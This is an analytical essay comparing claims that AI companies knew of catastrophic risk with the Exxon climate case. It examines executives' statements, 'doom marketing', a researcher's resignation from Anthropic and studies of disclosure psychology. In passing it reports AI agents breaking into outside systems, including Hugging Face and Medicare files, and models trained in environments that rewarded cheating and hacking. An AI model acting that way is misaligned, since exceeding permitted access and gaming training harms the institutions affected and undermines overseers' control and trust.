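AI executives do not share a view of the danger, though the phrase "the industry knew" suggests that they do. Those who sell chips and cloud computing, and profit from the same boom, have mostly been reassuring. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, called the labs' fears a "distraction". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if they cannot contain their experiments. He seems to have meant this as a rebuke to careless labs, not a warning about AI itself.

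The table sets reassuring statements from four companies beside more worried statements. Most come from collections by Lovely and the Future of Life Institute, which end in 2024 and 2025, so some of the people quoted may think differently now.

| Company | Reassuring | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Huang, 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" | Huang, 2023: no AI should learn "without a human in the loop" |
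| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, 2024: such fears are "complete B.S." | Zuckerberg, 2024: a focus on bioweapons "makes a lot of sense" |
| Microsoft | Chief executive Satya Nadella, 2023: "not at all worried about AGI showing up" | Chief technology officer Kevin Scott signs the 2023 statement on extinction |
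| Google | Chief executive Sundar Pichai, 2025: the biggest risk "could be missing out" | Pichai, 2023: the downside is that humanity loses control of the technology |

(AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

Microsoft's two most senior figures on AI took different sides on catastrophic risk within weeks of each other, and Google's chief executive has taken both sides. An accuser therefore has to name a specific company, and preferably a person. The case is much easier to make against Anthropic than against Nvidia, whose chief executive has said for years that he isn't worried.

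An accuser might suspect the reassuring executives of concealment, as Exxon's critics suspected Raymond. The nearest thing to evidence is a 2014 episode that Lovely recounts from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. That shows concern for Facebook's reputation, but not that Zuckerberg privately believed the warnings. Exxon's critics had that kind of evidence in the company's own research.

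### Whether a personal probability is knowledge

Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's projections against later temperatures, but nobody can test Amodei's 25% in that way. Suppose that one executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 1%, and that no catastrophe happens. The first had given that outcome a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by

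0.99 ÷ 0.75 = 1.32

or about 1.3 to 1, which is next to nothing. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the first executive by 25 to 1, but there may be nobody left to do the arithmetic.

Exxon's managers could not check their forecasts in advance either, but those forecasts rested on a physical theory and agreed with outside research. AI researchers have no comparable theory for estimating the odds of a catastrophe from how present models behave, and they disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That minority is large enough to be alarming, but it is far from the "clear scientific consensus" that Exxon's Roger Cohen described.

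AI executives don't have foreknowledge in the sense of knowing what will happen, but the accusation doesn't require it. A man who drives home drunk doesn't know that he will hit anyone, and he will probably get home safely. We blame him because he knew he was putting other people in danger. An executive who says his work carries a 10% chance of disaster is in a similar position, since recklessness depends on the risk a person is aware of, not the outcome.

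However, nobody can be aware of a risk that does not exist. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, Amodei will have had a false belief and no foreknowledge. He would still have chosen to go ahead with something he thought might wreck civilization, and many people would blame him for that, much as they would blame someone who pulled the trigger of a gun he wrongly believed to be loaded. But their complaint would be about his character and judgment, because he wouldn't have put anyone in real danger.

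The AI record is better evidence than Exxon's in another respect, because the decision-makers have stated the probabilities of catastrophe themselves. Exxon's accusers had to show that its scientists' findings reached the people who made decisions, whereas Amodei can't claim that his researchers' warnings never reached him.

The facts in the prospectus about Anthropic's existing models come closer to the Exxon kind of knowledge. Its models broke into outside systems, and other people could in principle verify the details. But Anthropic wrote that it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, and a break-in during a badly contained test is far less serious than extinction. The danger the company can document is therefore much smaller than the one its chief executive describes.

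### The charge that the danger is a sales pitch

A stated probability is evidence of what someone believes only if he means it, and many critics think AI executives don't. According to Ghaffary, critics usually suspect the executives of advertising how powerful their products are, presenting themselves as the best people to look after those products, or seeking rules that favour the leading companies. The charge, which Bloomberg shortens to "doom marketing", has supporters across the political spectrum, and Donald Trump has called the warnings "a hoax".

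AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, published a detailed version of the charge. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, starts from December 1953, when the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the science on smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, saying little about harms already documented, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and talking instead about an apocalypse that might come one day.

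His best evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The statement on extinction followed in May. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

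Von der Leyen's speech shows that she had heard the warning. It is much harder to establish that the warning changed her policy, because she had other reasons to go easy on the industry, including plenty of lobbying unrelated to extinction. Kayser-Bril's timing argument also doesn't fit well with warnings made before 2023. Musk was warning about AI in 2014 and Altman in 2015, before either of them had a chatbot to sell and before anyone had drafted the AI Act.

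Lovely, writing more than a year before Kayser-Bril's article, replies that if fear of extinction is good for business, the companies with the most to gain should be spreading it. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion, and at the end of that period nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Yet Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The others mostly said, as one would expect of corporate executives, that AI would do enormous good and that its risks were manageable.

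If the warnings were a sales technique, founders should give more of them as they have more to sell. Lovely found the opposite. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI came closer to making a profit, and in October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks the founders' fears were genuine and that investors, lawyers and regulators gave them reasons to keep quiet. An employee at one of the companies told him privately that the concern was "usually" sincere.

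The argument based on which companies warn of danger is weaker than it first appears. Nvidia sells chips to every lab and would gain nothing from public alarm or from licensing that slowed its customers. A young company that sells a frontier model might gain from both, since alarm makes its product seem powerful and licensing keeps out smaller rivals. Nvidia's silence therefore counts against the idea that all of big tech invented the danger, but not against the narrower charge that Anthropic and OpenAI find it useful. A reader commenting on Lovely's article similarly suggested that executives' statements might follow their different market strategies.

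Events since 2024 have also complicated his account of the timing, because Amodei has become more outspoken. In 2025 he told Big Technology, for *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems grew more powerful. In 2026 he called for a slowdown while his company was preparing what might be the largest share offering in history. He might do this because he believes the danger is getting closer, or because he wants to sell shares. Anthropic does court business customers by emphasizing its caution, and it told investors that it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy AI.

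The prospectus offers a rough test, because it was written to attract investors as well as to warn them. If the danger were mainly an advertisement, one might expect Anthropic to describe extinction vividly near the front. The founders' letter does mention that AI can serve "for ill as well as good", but the company left existential risk to the risk factors, in the careful wording that Mowshowitz complained about. It also didn't use extinction to distract from present harms. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's admissions that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood" and that the risks to children may be "particularly acute". The filing doesn't look much like doom marketing, though the test isn't decisive, because lawyers usually insist on such disclosures.

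Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence of what they believe than their statements are. OpenAI told Ghaffary that it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some training over safety concerns, and in late September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Both decisions presumably cost it money. But OpenAI made them after its agents had broken into another company's website, and any firm might become careful after such an incident, whatever it thought about extinction. Anthropic's offer to slow down if everyone else does commits it to nothing until they agree. Anthropic has also said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, but the figure is hard to interpret because some safety research needs little computing power. Employees who have resigned over the danger,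 such as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, had less to gain from exaggerating it.

The most likely explanation is that the leaders of the frontier developers are mostly sincere and have also found their fears commercially useful. The early statements are hard to explain otherwise, and profiting from a belief does not make someone insincere. But these leaders very likely consider their companies' interests when deciding what to say and when.

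### Why the two accusations do not mix

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies both of knowing that their product could kill everyone and of making up that danger to sell it. These charges can't both be true of the same people and the same danger. If Altman invented the risk of extinction, he wasn't aware of a real one and can't be reckless for ignoring it. He would still have deceived the public, but by presenting an imaginary danger as real, whereas Exxon's critics accuse it of presenting a real danger as doubtful.

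The two charges also depend on conflicting readings of the same evidence. Critics can treat Altman's 2015 blog post as a confession only if he meant it, and as advertising only if he didn't. Each new warning strengthens one charge and weakens the other, and a company facing both can quote its critics against each other.

Some combinations of accusations are consistent. An executive who believes the risk is 1% but announces 25% has exaggerated the danger and is still taking a risk that most people would consider intolerable. Different companies may also deserve different accusations. A critic can also say that the executives are either deceiving the public or gambling with people's lives, without claiming to know which. That argument is logically sound, but it leaves the public unsure what to be angry about.

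Kayser-Bril's position is consistent because he is talking about two separate dangers. He says the companies use a speculative catastrophe to distract people from real, documented harms, and points out that Meta and YouTube still answer evidence of addictive design by calling for more research, as the cigarette makers did. Someone who takes this view can accuse the companies of knowing about those harms, but can't also quote Amodei's 25% as proof that they knew about the risk of extinction.

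## What insiders add when the danger is already public

Outsiders have to judge from speeches, filings and spending whether AI executives mean their warnings. Employees can judge better because they hear what senior people say in private and see things the company never announces. The campaigns against tobacco and oil relied on this kind of inside material. It is less clear what an employee can add when the chief executive has already told interviewers that the product might wreck civilization.

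### Whistleblowing and dissent

A whistleblower is an insider who reveals wrongdoing or danger that the employer has not disclosed. An insider who protests about facts that anyone can look up is a public dissenter. An Exxon employee who had given the confidential 1982 primer to a newspaper would have been a whistleblower. If he had resigned because oil was warming the planet, and cited papers that Exxon's scientists had published, he would have been a dissenter. The dissenter may well have the better argument, but only the whistleblower can show that the company knew more than it said.

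Insiders at an AI company may still have hidden facts to disclose, such as an accident the company kept quiet or a safety test it skipped. Insiders can also report whether executives express the same fears in private as in public, which is evidence for or against the charge that the danger is a sales pitch.

An insider can also reveal that the company has no plan for the danger it describes. When a surgeon warns that an operation is risky, the patient still assumes the surgeon knows how to perform it. An executive who talks about extinction and then about his company's safety research similarly suggests that the company knows how to handle the danger. If its researchers say they don't yet know how to make the product safe, the risk becomes much harder to justify, which strengthens a charge of recklessness.

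### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that year, refused to sign even though refusing could have cost him $2 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. After journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

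In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses that covered criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

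The exit terms help an accuser because they give departing staff a financial reason to stay silent, which makes it more likely that the public heard less than the staff knew. But the terms don't show what the staff knew, and many employers with no catastrophic risk to hide use similar clauses to protect their reputations.

Kokotajlo's case suggests what OpenAI's clause may have kept from the public. He went on to start a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. That is far higher than the figures executives usually give, and people deciding how much to trust OpenAI would have wanted to hear it from someone who had worked there. Still, his estimate is an opinion about a danger that Altman had discussed in public since 2015, so by 2024 the clause could no longer hide the danger itself, though it could hide how worried the staff were.

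### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over.

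According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian report that translates most of the thread, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilization. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were caught in a race and believed that no one else who got there first would act responsibly. He argued that no private company should be starting such a gamble. He was hopeful about cooperation, though, because recent accidents had made an agreement between American companies more feasible.

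Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, and many of his supporters and critics also used the word. He rejects it. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss privately. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News was more critical of Coxon but agreed that he was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he disclosed no non-public information about its practices.

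Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who ignored a warning. She thinks regulators would have found such evidence easier to act on. She is right about regulators, but Coxon may have had no such evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would have to "cut corners" later. He was objecting to the race itself, which the companies conduct openly.

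Nobody could have leaked test results for a system that has not been built, either. Coxon fears future systems that improve themselves. In September he told Fox News that the risk of present models taking control was still minimal, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). An insider could still leak a company's plans for building a self-improving system, and those plans would matter a good deal if they differed from what the company had announced.

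### Private fear and public phrasing

In one post, Coxon wrote that the warnings were no "marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the episode, quotes the rest of the claim, that the same people "express fear privately". If so, executives have been understating their fear, whereas critics of "doom marketing" suspect them of exaggerating it.

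Coxon says he heard these people himself, and he had worked at both companies. But he named nobody and described no particular conversation, so an outsider can't compare private remarks with public ones, as Supran and his colleagues did with Exxon's papers. The gap he describes is also narrower than Exxon's. Raymond told the public that scientists could not say whether humans were warming the planet, while the AI executives Coxon seems to have in mind concede the danger but describe it mildly. A mild tone can mislead people about how seriously to take a warning, but an accuser will find it much harder to prove that a tone was misleading than that a statement was false.

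Amodei himself has made a blunter accusation, saying in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. This is a striking accusation from a chief executive in the industry, but the remark identifies no company and no lie, and executives in the industry have never agreed about the danger. It remains an unproven allegation of concealment until someone connects it to a particular statement and to evidence that the speaker knew better.

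### Colleagues who agreed

The replies to Coxon were more informative than his thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to have one.

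The admission that the company has no plan matters more than the personal estimate of catastrophe. Amodei had been giving such estimates for years, so another one changed little, even from someone close to the research. The admission about the plan is a claim about the present state of the company's work, and Hubinger is in charge of much of that work. It is also more definite than the prospectus Anthropic filed seven weeks later, in which the company only declined to promise success, a disclaimer a lawyer could write about almost any undertaking.

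According to Diena.lt's *DI tyrėjas*, a Lithuanian report, Hubinger described the danger from current models as small. The missing plan is for superintelligence, which Anthropic could in principle decline to build until it has such a plan. An accuser is left with the charge that the company would be reckless if it built such a system without knowing how to control it. The charge becomes more urgent if, as Amodei says, AI has begun to speed up its own development.

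Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes both as Anthropic researchers, but according to Hindustan Times, Benton had left in late August to join METR, which tests AI models. He and Coxon had also been on the same British team at an international mathematics contest. Benton therefore isn't a wholly independent witness, though none of this makes him unreliable.

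Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected similar statements from six people then working at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and asked why they had taken so long. The question is a little unfair, since more than 1,000 employees had signed a letter in July about slowing down. Still, people who share a worry may each keep quiet until they see colleagues speak. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who also criticised Anthropic's prospectus, called the episode a preference cascade, a sudden rush of people revealing views they already held.

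These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly common among safety researchers, but poor evidence of how common it is among all staff. People who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post, and some may not have wanted to contradict a popular thread. The replies also don't show that the fear is correct. Astral Codex Ten defends the warnings partly by arguing that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried as company staff. If that is true, insiders are not relying on a secret discovery.

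### Agreement from the top, and a rejection

Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." An accused company would normally dispute such a charge or decline to comment, as OpenAI did. Amodei's account of the resignation also spared his own company. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he said that Coxon regarded Anthropic as the most responsible player and "was calling out the dynamic of the industry as a whole".

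That is only partly fair to Coxon, whose first post named Anthropic and said that it was not acting responsibly. A company can be the most responsible in its industry and still fall short. But Amodei is right that Coxon puts most of the blame on competition. Coxon has said that he believes the leaders of both companies do want to develop AI safely, Exame reports, and that the problem is the pressure on them. He told Axios that this pressure could produce "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which then helps people justify going ahead. (Whether the race excuses anyone is a separate matter.)

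On CNN, Amodei would not endorse a single probability of extinction, although he had offered figures before. He said a fixed number makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice", when the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could be even higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one. IBTimes Australia's *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper* presents this as resistance to oversimplifying the risk. His point about forecasting is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce his responsibility, because if the outcome depends on what people choose, it depends partly on what Anthropic chooses.

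The two men also disagree about the remedy. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite". That overstates their disagreement, because both men want companies and governments to coordinate, and Coxon mentioned a ban only as something that might prove necessary. But paddo is right that the dispute is about the remedy. Once both sides accept the danger, an insider's resignation can't expose a false statement about it, and they can only argue over what someone who believes in the danger ought to do.

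Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that he admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future, and he called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, Hindustan Times reports. The headline of Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, describes him as calling the worries "made up". Huang publicly denied the danger, but an Exxon-like accusation would also need evidence that he privately believes in it. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could not supply that evidence.

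### Reach, money and credibility

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Executives had been issuing warnings for a decade before Coxon's post made them news. A statement can be public without most people having heard it, so a dissenter can bring it to their attention without disclosing anything new. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development, responded that the "very people building this technology admit" the threat.

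The size of the audience is weak evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg attributes much of it to timing, since voters had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to think badly of the industry. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. In the preference cascade that Mowshowitz described, the researchers were revealing beliefs they already had, whereas members of the public may have been forming new ones.

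Coxon's money also became an issue. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept his OpenAI shares, and at Stanford on 9 November the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* recounts the exchange, which drew ridicule online. Within days he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations but named none, according to The Standard (2026).

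His shares are weak evidence about whether he believes his warning. If the thread made regulation more likely and OpenAI less valuable, he stood to lose money. Readers can treat the shares as a motive for exaggerating only if they already think that talk of extinction raises share prices. Holding the shares did more damage to his authority as an accuser, because a man who condemns others for profiting from a gamble while keeping his own stake in it is easy to dismiss. His pledge mostly repairs that damage, if he carries it out.

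At Stanford, Coxon also made a stronger accusation than any in his thread, alleging that a public position is false. He said the companies want to go as fast as possible and "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. But Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published his essay on pacing, so he can't have seen how Anthropic's leaders discussed it internally afterwards. He may have inferred this insincerity from the companies' incentives, as any outsider could. Minutes of a meeting at which executives agreed to offer a slowdown they didn't intend would give campaigners something close to the 1988 Exxon memo on emphasizing uncertainty.

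### Accidents that came out late

The facts still hidden are more likely to be about what existing models have already done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, and for about three months the public debate about this kind of AI behaviour did not include the incident.

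This differs from the Coxon case in almost every respect that matters to an accuser. The event had already happened, and other people can check it against computer logs. It affected an identifiable institution with an obvious interest in hearing about it promptly. The Australian government could not have learned from an executive's general warning that someone had opened its files. A company that speaks openly about extinction risk can still hide a recent accident, and its openness may even help it, because people tend to trust a company that volunteers bad news.

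A delay in disclosure is not necessarily concealment. An accuser needs to know when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company told the people affected. The Medicare files incident happened in June and OpenAI told the people affected in September, so the charge of concealment depends on when OpenAI found out. If it found out in June and waited, it withheld a known fact for three months. If it found out only in September, the delay is evidence of poor monitoring, which is alarming for a different reason.

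Developers can be late to discover problems in their own systems. In the summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations, in tests that dated back to April according to Anadolu Agency. Amodei has since described looking back over training and finding, "oops", that developers had mistakenly included environments that encouraged models to cheat and hack. Developers who are surprised by their own records have been careless, perhaps very careless, but they have not been hiding what they found.

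The companies have also disclosed some incidents voluntarily. On 17 September OpenAI announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026). Critics can call such announcements belated, but it is harder to accuse a company that publishes them of hiding what it knew, as Exxon has been accused of doing.

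A whistleblower in the strict sense could still add something here. An engineer with the internal alert could supply the missing date. An email in which a manager decided to hold the news back until after a product launch would supply the motive too. Either would give an AI company's accusers the kind of evidence that Exxon's accusers found in the archives. Forlini's demand for emails and screenshots makes much more sense for incidents like these than for Coxon's complaint about the race.

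Of these cases, only late disclosure could recreate an Exxon-like gap between what a company knew and what it told the public, and only if the company knew and kept quiet. OpenAI's exit terms made such a gap easier to maintain but don't prove that one existed. Coxon and Hubinger mainly confirmed that the industry's stated fear is genuine and that Anthropic has no solution yet, which supports a charge of recklessness but adds little to a charge of concealment. Proof that a company covered up an accident would fall well short of showing that it had hidden the risk of extinction, but it would give the public good reason to doubt that the company would report the next accident in time.

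## How an admission can weaken the accusation

The journalists who published Exxon's papers in 2015 had a story because the papers contradicted the company's public statements. A leaked memo in which an AI executive worried about extinction would be much less newsworthy, since several executives have said the same thing in interviews. An admission can also make the accused seem honest, soften the charge of hypocrisy, and make governments and even campaigners want to consult them. Psychologists have tested versions of these effects, though mostly with modest wrongs that were already over.

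### Nothing left to expose

Campaigns depend on news coverage, and journalists want something new to report. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) studied what happens when an organisation in a crisis publishes the damaging information itself. Participants then paid less attention to the negative publicity that followed, and the attention they did pay did less harm to the organisation's reputation. A critic who repeats what an organisation has already admitted therefore reaches fewer people and persuades a smaller share of them.

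One explanation is commodity theory, the idea in psychology that people value information more when it seems scarce. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) discusses how the theory applies to confessions. Exxon's 1982 primer was interesting partly because it was marked as not for outside distribution. Altman's 2015 blog post lacks that appeal because it has always been public.

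An admitted danger can still make news. Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's prospectus both put it back in the headlines by giving reporters a new reason to write about it. But campaigners can't plan for this publicity as they could with a cache of documents, because they have to wait for an insider to resign or a company to file something.

### Stealing thunder

One way trial lawyers handle a damaging fact about a client is to mention it before the other side can. Psychologists call this stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it with two mock trials. In one, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. The first left out damaging evidence about the defendant, the second had the prosecutor raise it, and the third had the defence lawyer raise it before the prosecutor repeated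 it. In the other trial, 148 students heard a negligence case with damaging evidence about the plaintiff's key witness, and in one version the witness disclosed it himself.

In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it damaged was the one to disclose it. The researchers' analysis suggested that disclosure affected verdicts by making the people who disclosed the evidence seem more credible.

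*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the tactic worked even when nobody tried to play the evidence down. Mock jurors came to interpret the evidence itself as less damaging. Something similar may happen when an executive calmly mentions a 25% chance of disaster on a podcast. Listeners may conclude from his calm that the number can't mean what it seems to mean.

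The best evidence on the size of the benefit comes from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, who pooled six of their own experiments with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates. Participants read about either a politician whose team had taken money from a prohibited donor or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient after surgery. They learned of the offence either from the man himself or from somebody else. In the main experiment, which used the politician, participants rated his trustworthiness at 4.75 on a nine-point scale when he confessed and 3.76 when a committee exposed him.

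Across all six experiments, confessing first had a correlation of 0.13 with trustworthiness, 0.09 with credibility, and 0.08 with expertise. These effects are small. Even the largest accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings, although a small shift in the opinions of millions of people can matter. None of the experiments included a version in which Brian had done nothing wrong, so they can't show how much of the damage his confession repaired.

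Brian seemed even more trustworthy if he explained why he was confessing, for example by saying that he did not want to break the public's trust. According to the paper, the explanation increased his trustworthiness as much as the confession had, but the paper's test statistics (3.61 for the explanation and 6.97 for the confession) imply an increase only about half as large. Either way, AI executives probably gain more trust from their warnings if they present them as a duty to the public.

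Studies of companies have found similar results. In three experiments, Fennis and Stroebe's *Softening the blow* found that people trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose it, when it disclosed a negative event itself. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that when a product had caused harm, disclosing first was better than being exposed by others. Companies that already had a good reputation also kept more trust after disclosing, though this may only show that people keep trusting companies they already trusted. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the benefit of disclosing first may vary with culture.

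*Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* proposes that an organisation that discloses a crisis itself can avoid explicitly accepting or rejecting responsibility. This is the most troubling proposal for an accuser, because an audience impressed by a company's candour may never ask whose fault a disaster would be. Anthropic's prospectus shows how this might work, since its main sentence on existential risk reports "concerns" and does not say who would be to blame.

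The tactic stops working when people notice it. In experiments by Dolnik and colleagues, it failed once the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, likewise found that the benefit disappeared when participants were aware that a company's crisis message was meant to persuade them. AI's critics could point out the tactic in the same way. They would not need to claim that the warnings are false, as people who call them "doom marketing" often do, only that a true warning can still be used to disarm the people who hear it.

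### When the wrong continues

These experiments fit the AI companies badly, because a company that admits a risk of catastrophe is describing something it is doing on purpose and intends to continue. Brian's offences looked accidental, as the researchers acknowledge, and he never followed a confession by announcing that he would accept more prohibited donations. In the main experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, he always gave the money back. Some of the other five experiments left out any such repair, and confession seemed to help just as much.

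What a company does after disclosing a crisis also affects how people judge it. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, asked 286 Koreans what they thought of companies that reveal their own crises. Some saw the disclosure as one more selfish and irresponsible tactic. A further experiment with 426 people varied who disclosed the crisis, how transparent the company was, and whether its follow-up actions were good or poor. Companies that disclosed first were judged more ethical overall, but they needed good follow-up actions to gain credibility.

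Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, studied a situation closer to that of a company that continues after admitting a risk. Participants read about a chairman who approved a project that would raise profits and harm the environment. Depending on the version, he then said he felt guilty, said he felt ashamed, or expressed no emotion. Some participants also read that he made a similar decision two weeks later. Participants rated his hypocrisy from 1 to 7.

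| What the chairman expressed before repeating the decision | Hypocrisy, first study (242 people) | Hypocrisy, second study (250 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 6.65 | 6.45 |
| Shame | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Nothing | 3.56 | 3.89 |

(Each study's total includes people who read about only one decision.)

The second study suggests that the remorseful chairman did so badly because people took his guilt as a promise to act differently, which he then broke. Among participants who knew of only one decision, 62% of those who read that he felt guilty expected him to reject similar proposals in future, compared with 28% of those who read about a chairman who expressed nothing.

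AI executives may escape much of this penalty, because they have mostly expressed worry about the future rather than guilt about the past, and they openly continue to develop AI. They are more exposed when they call for restraint. Anthropic released a new model soon after Amodei's essay on pacing. He broke no promise, because his offer to slow down was conditional, but people who remember only the headline may feel that he did. Choi's ratings also measure hypocrisy, not blame for the environmental harm, and the study describes its scenarios as mild, so it remains unclear how people would judge a chairman who was endangering everyone.

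### Honest hypocrites

An executive who warns about AI and builds it anyway looks inconsistent, but inconsistency may bother people less than one would think. Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites for misleading them. Listeners assume that someone who condemns an act doesn't do it himself, so a hypocrite's condemnation falsely signals virtue.

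The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies. In the first, 619 people read about wrongs such as doping in a track team and cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only when they had no information about that character's own conduct. In the second, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than a direct statement of innocence did. In the third, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of someone who did so and denied it.

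Only the fourth study could help AI executives. It introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a wrong but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who committed the same wrong and kept quiet about it. In the final study, hypocrites admitted to an unrelated wrong of equal seriousness, but this did not help them.

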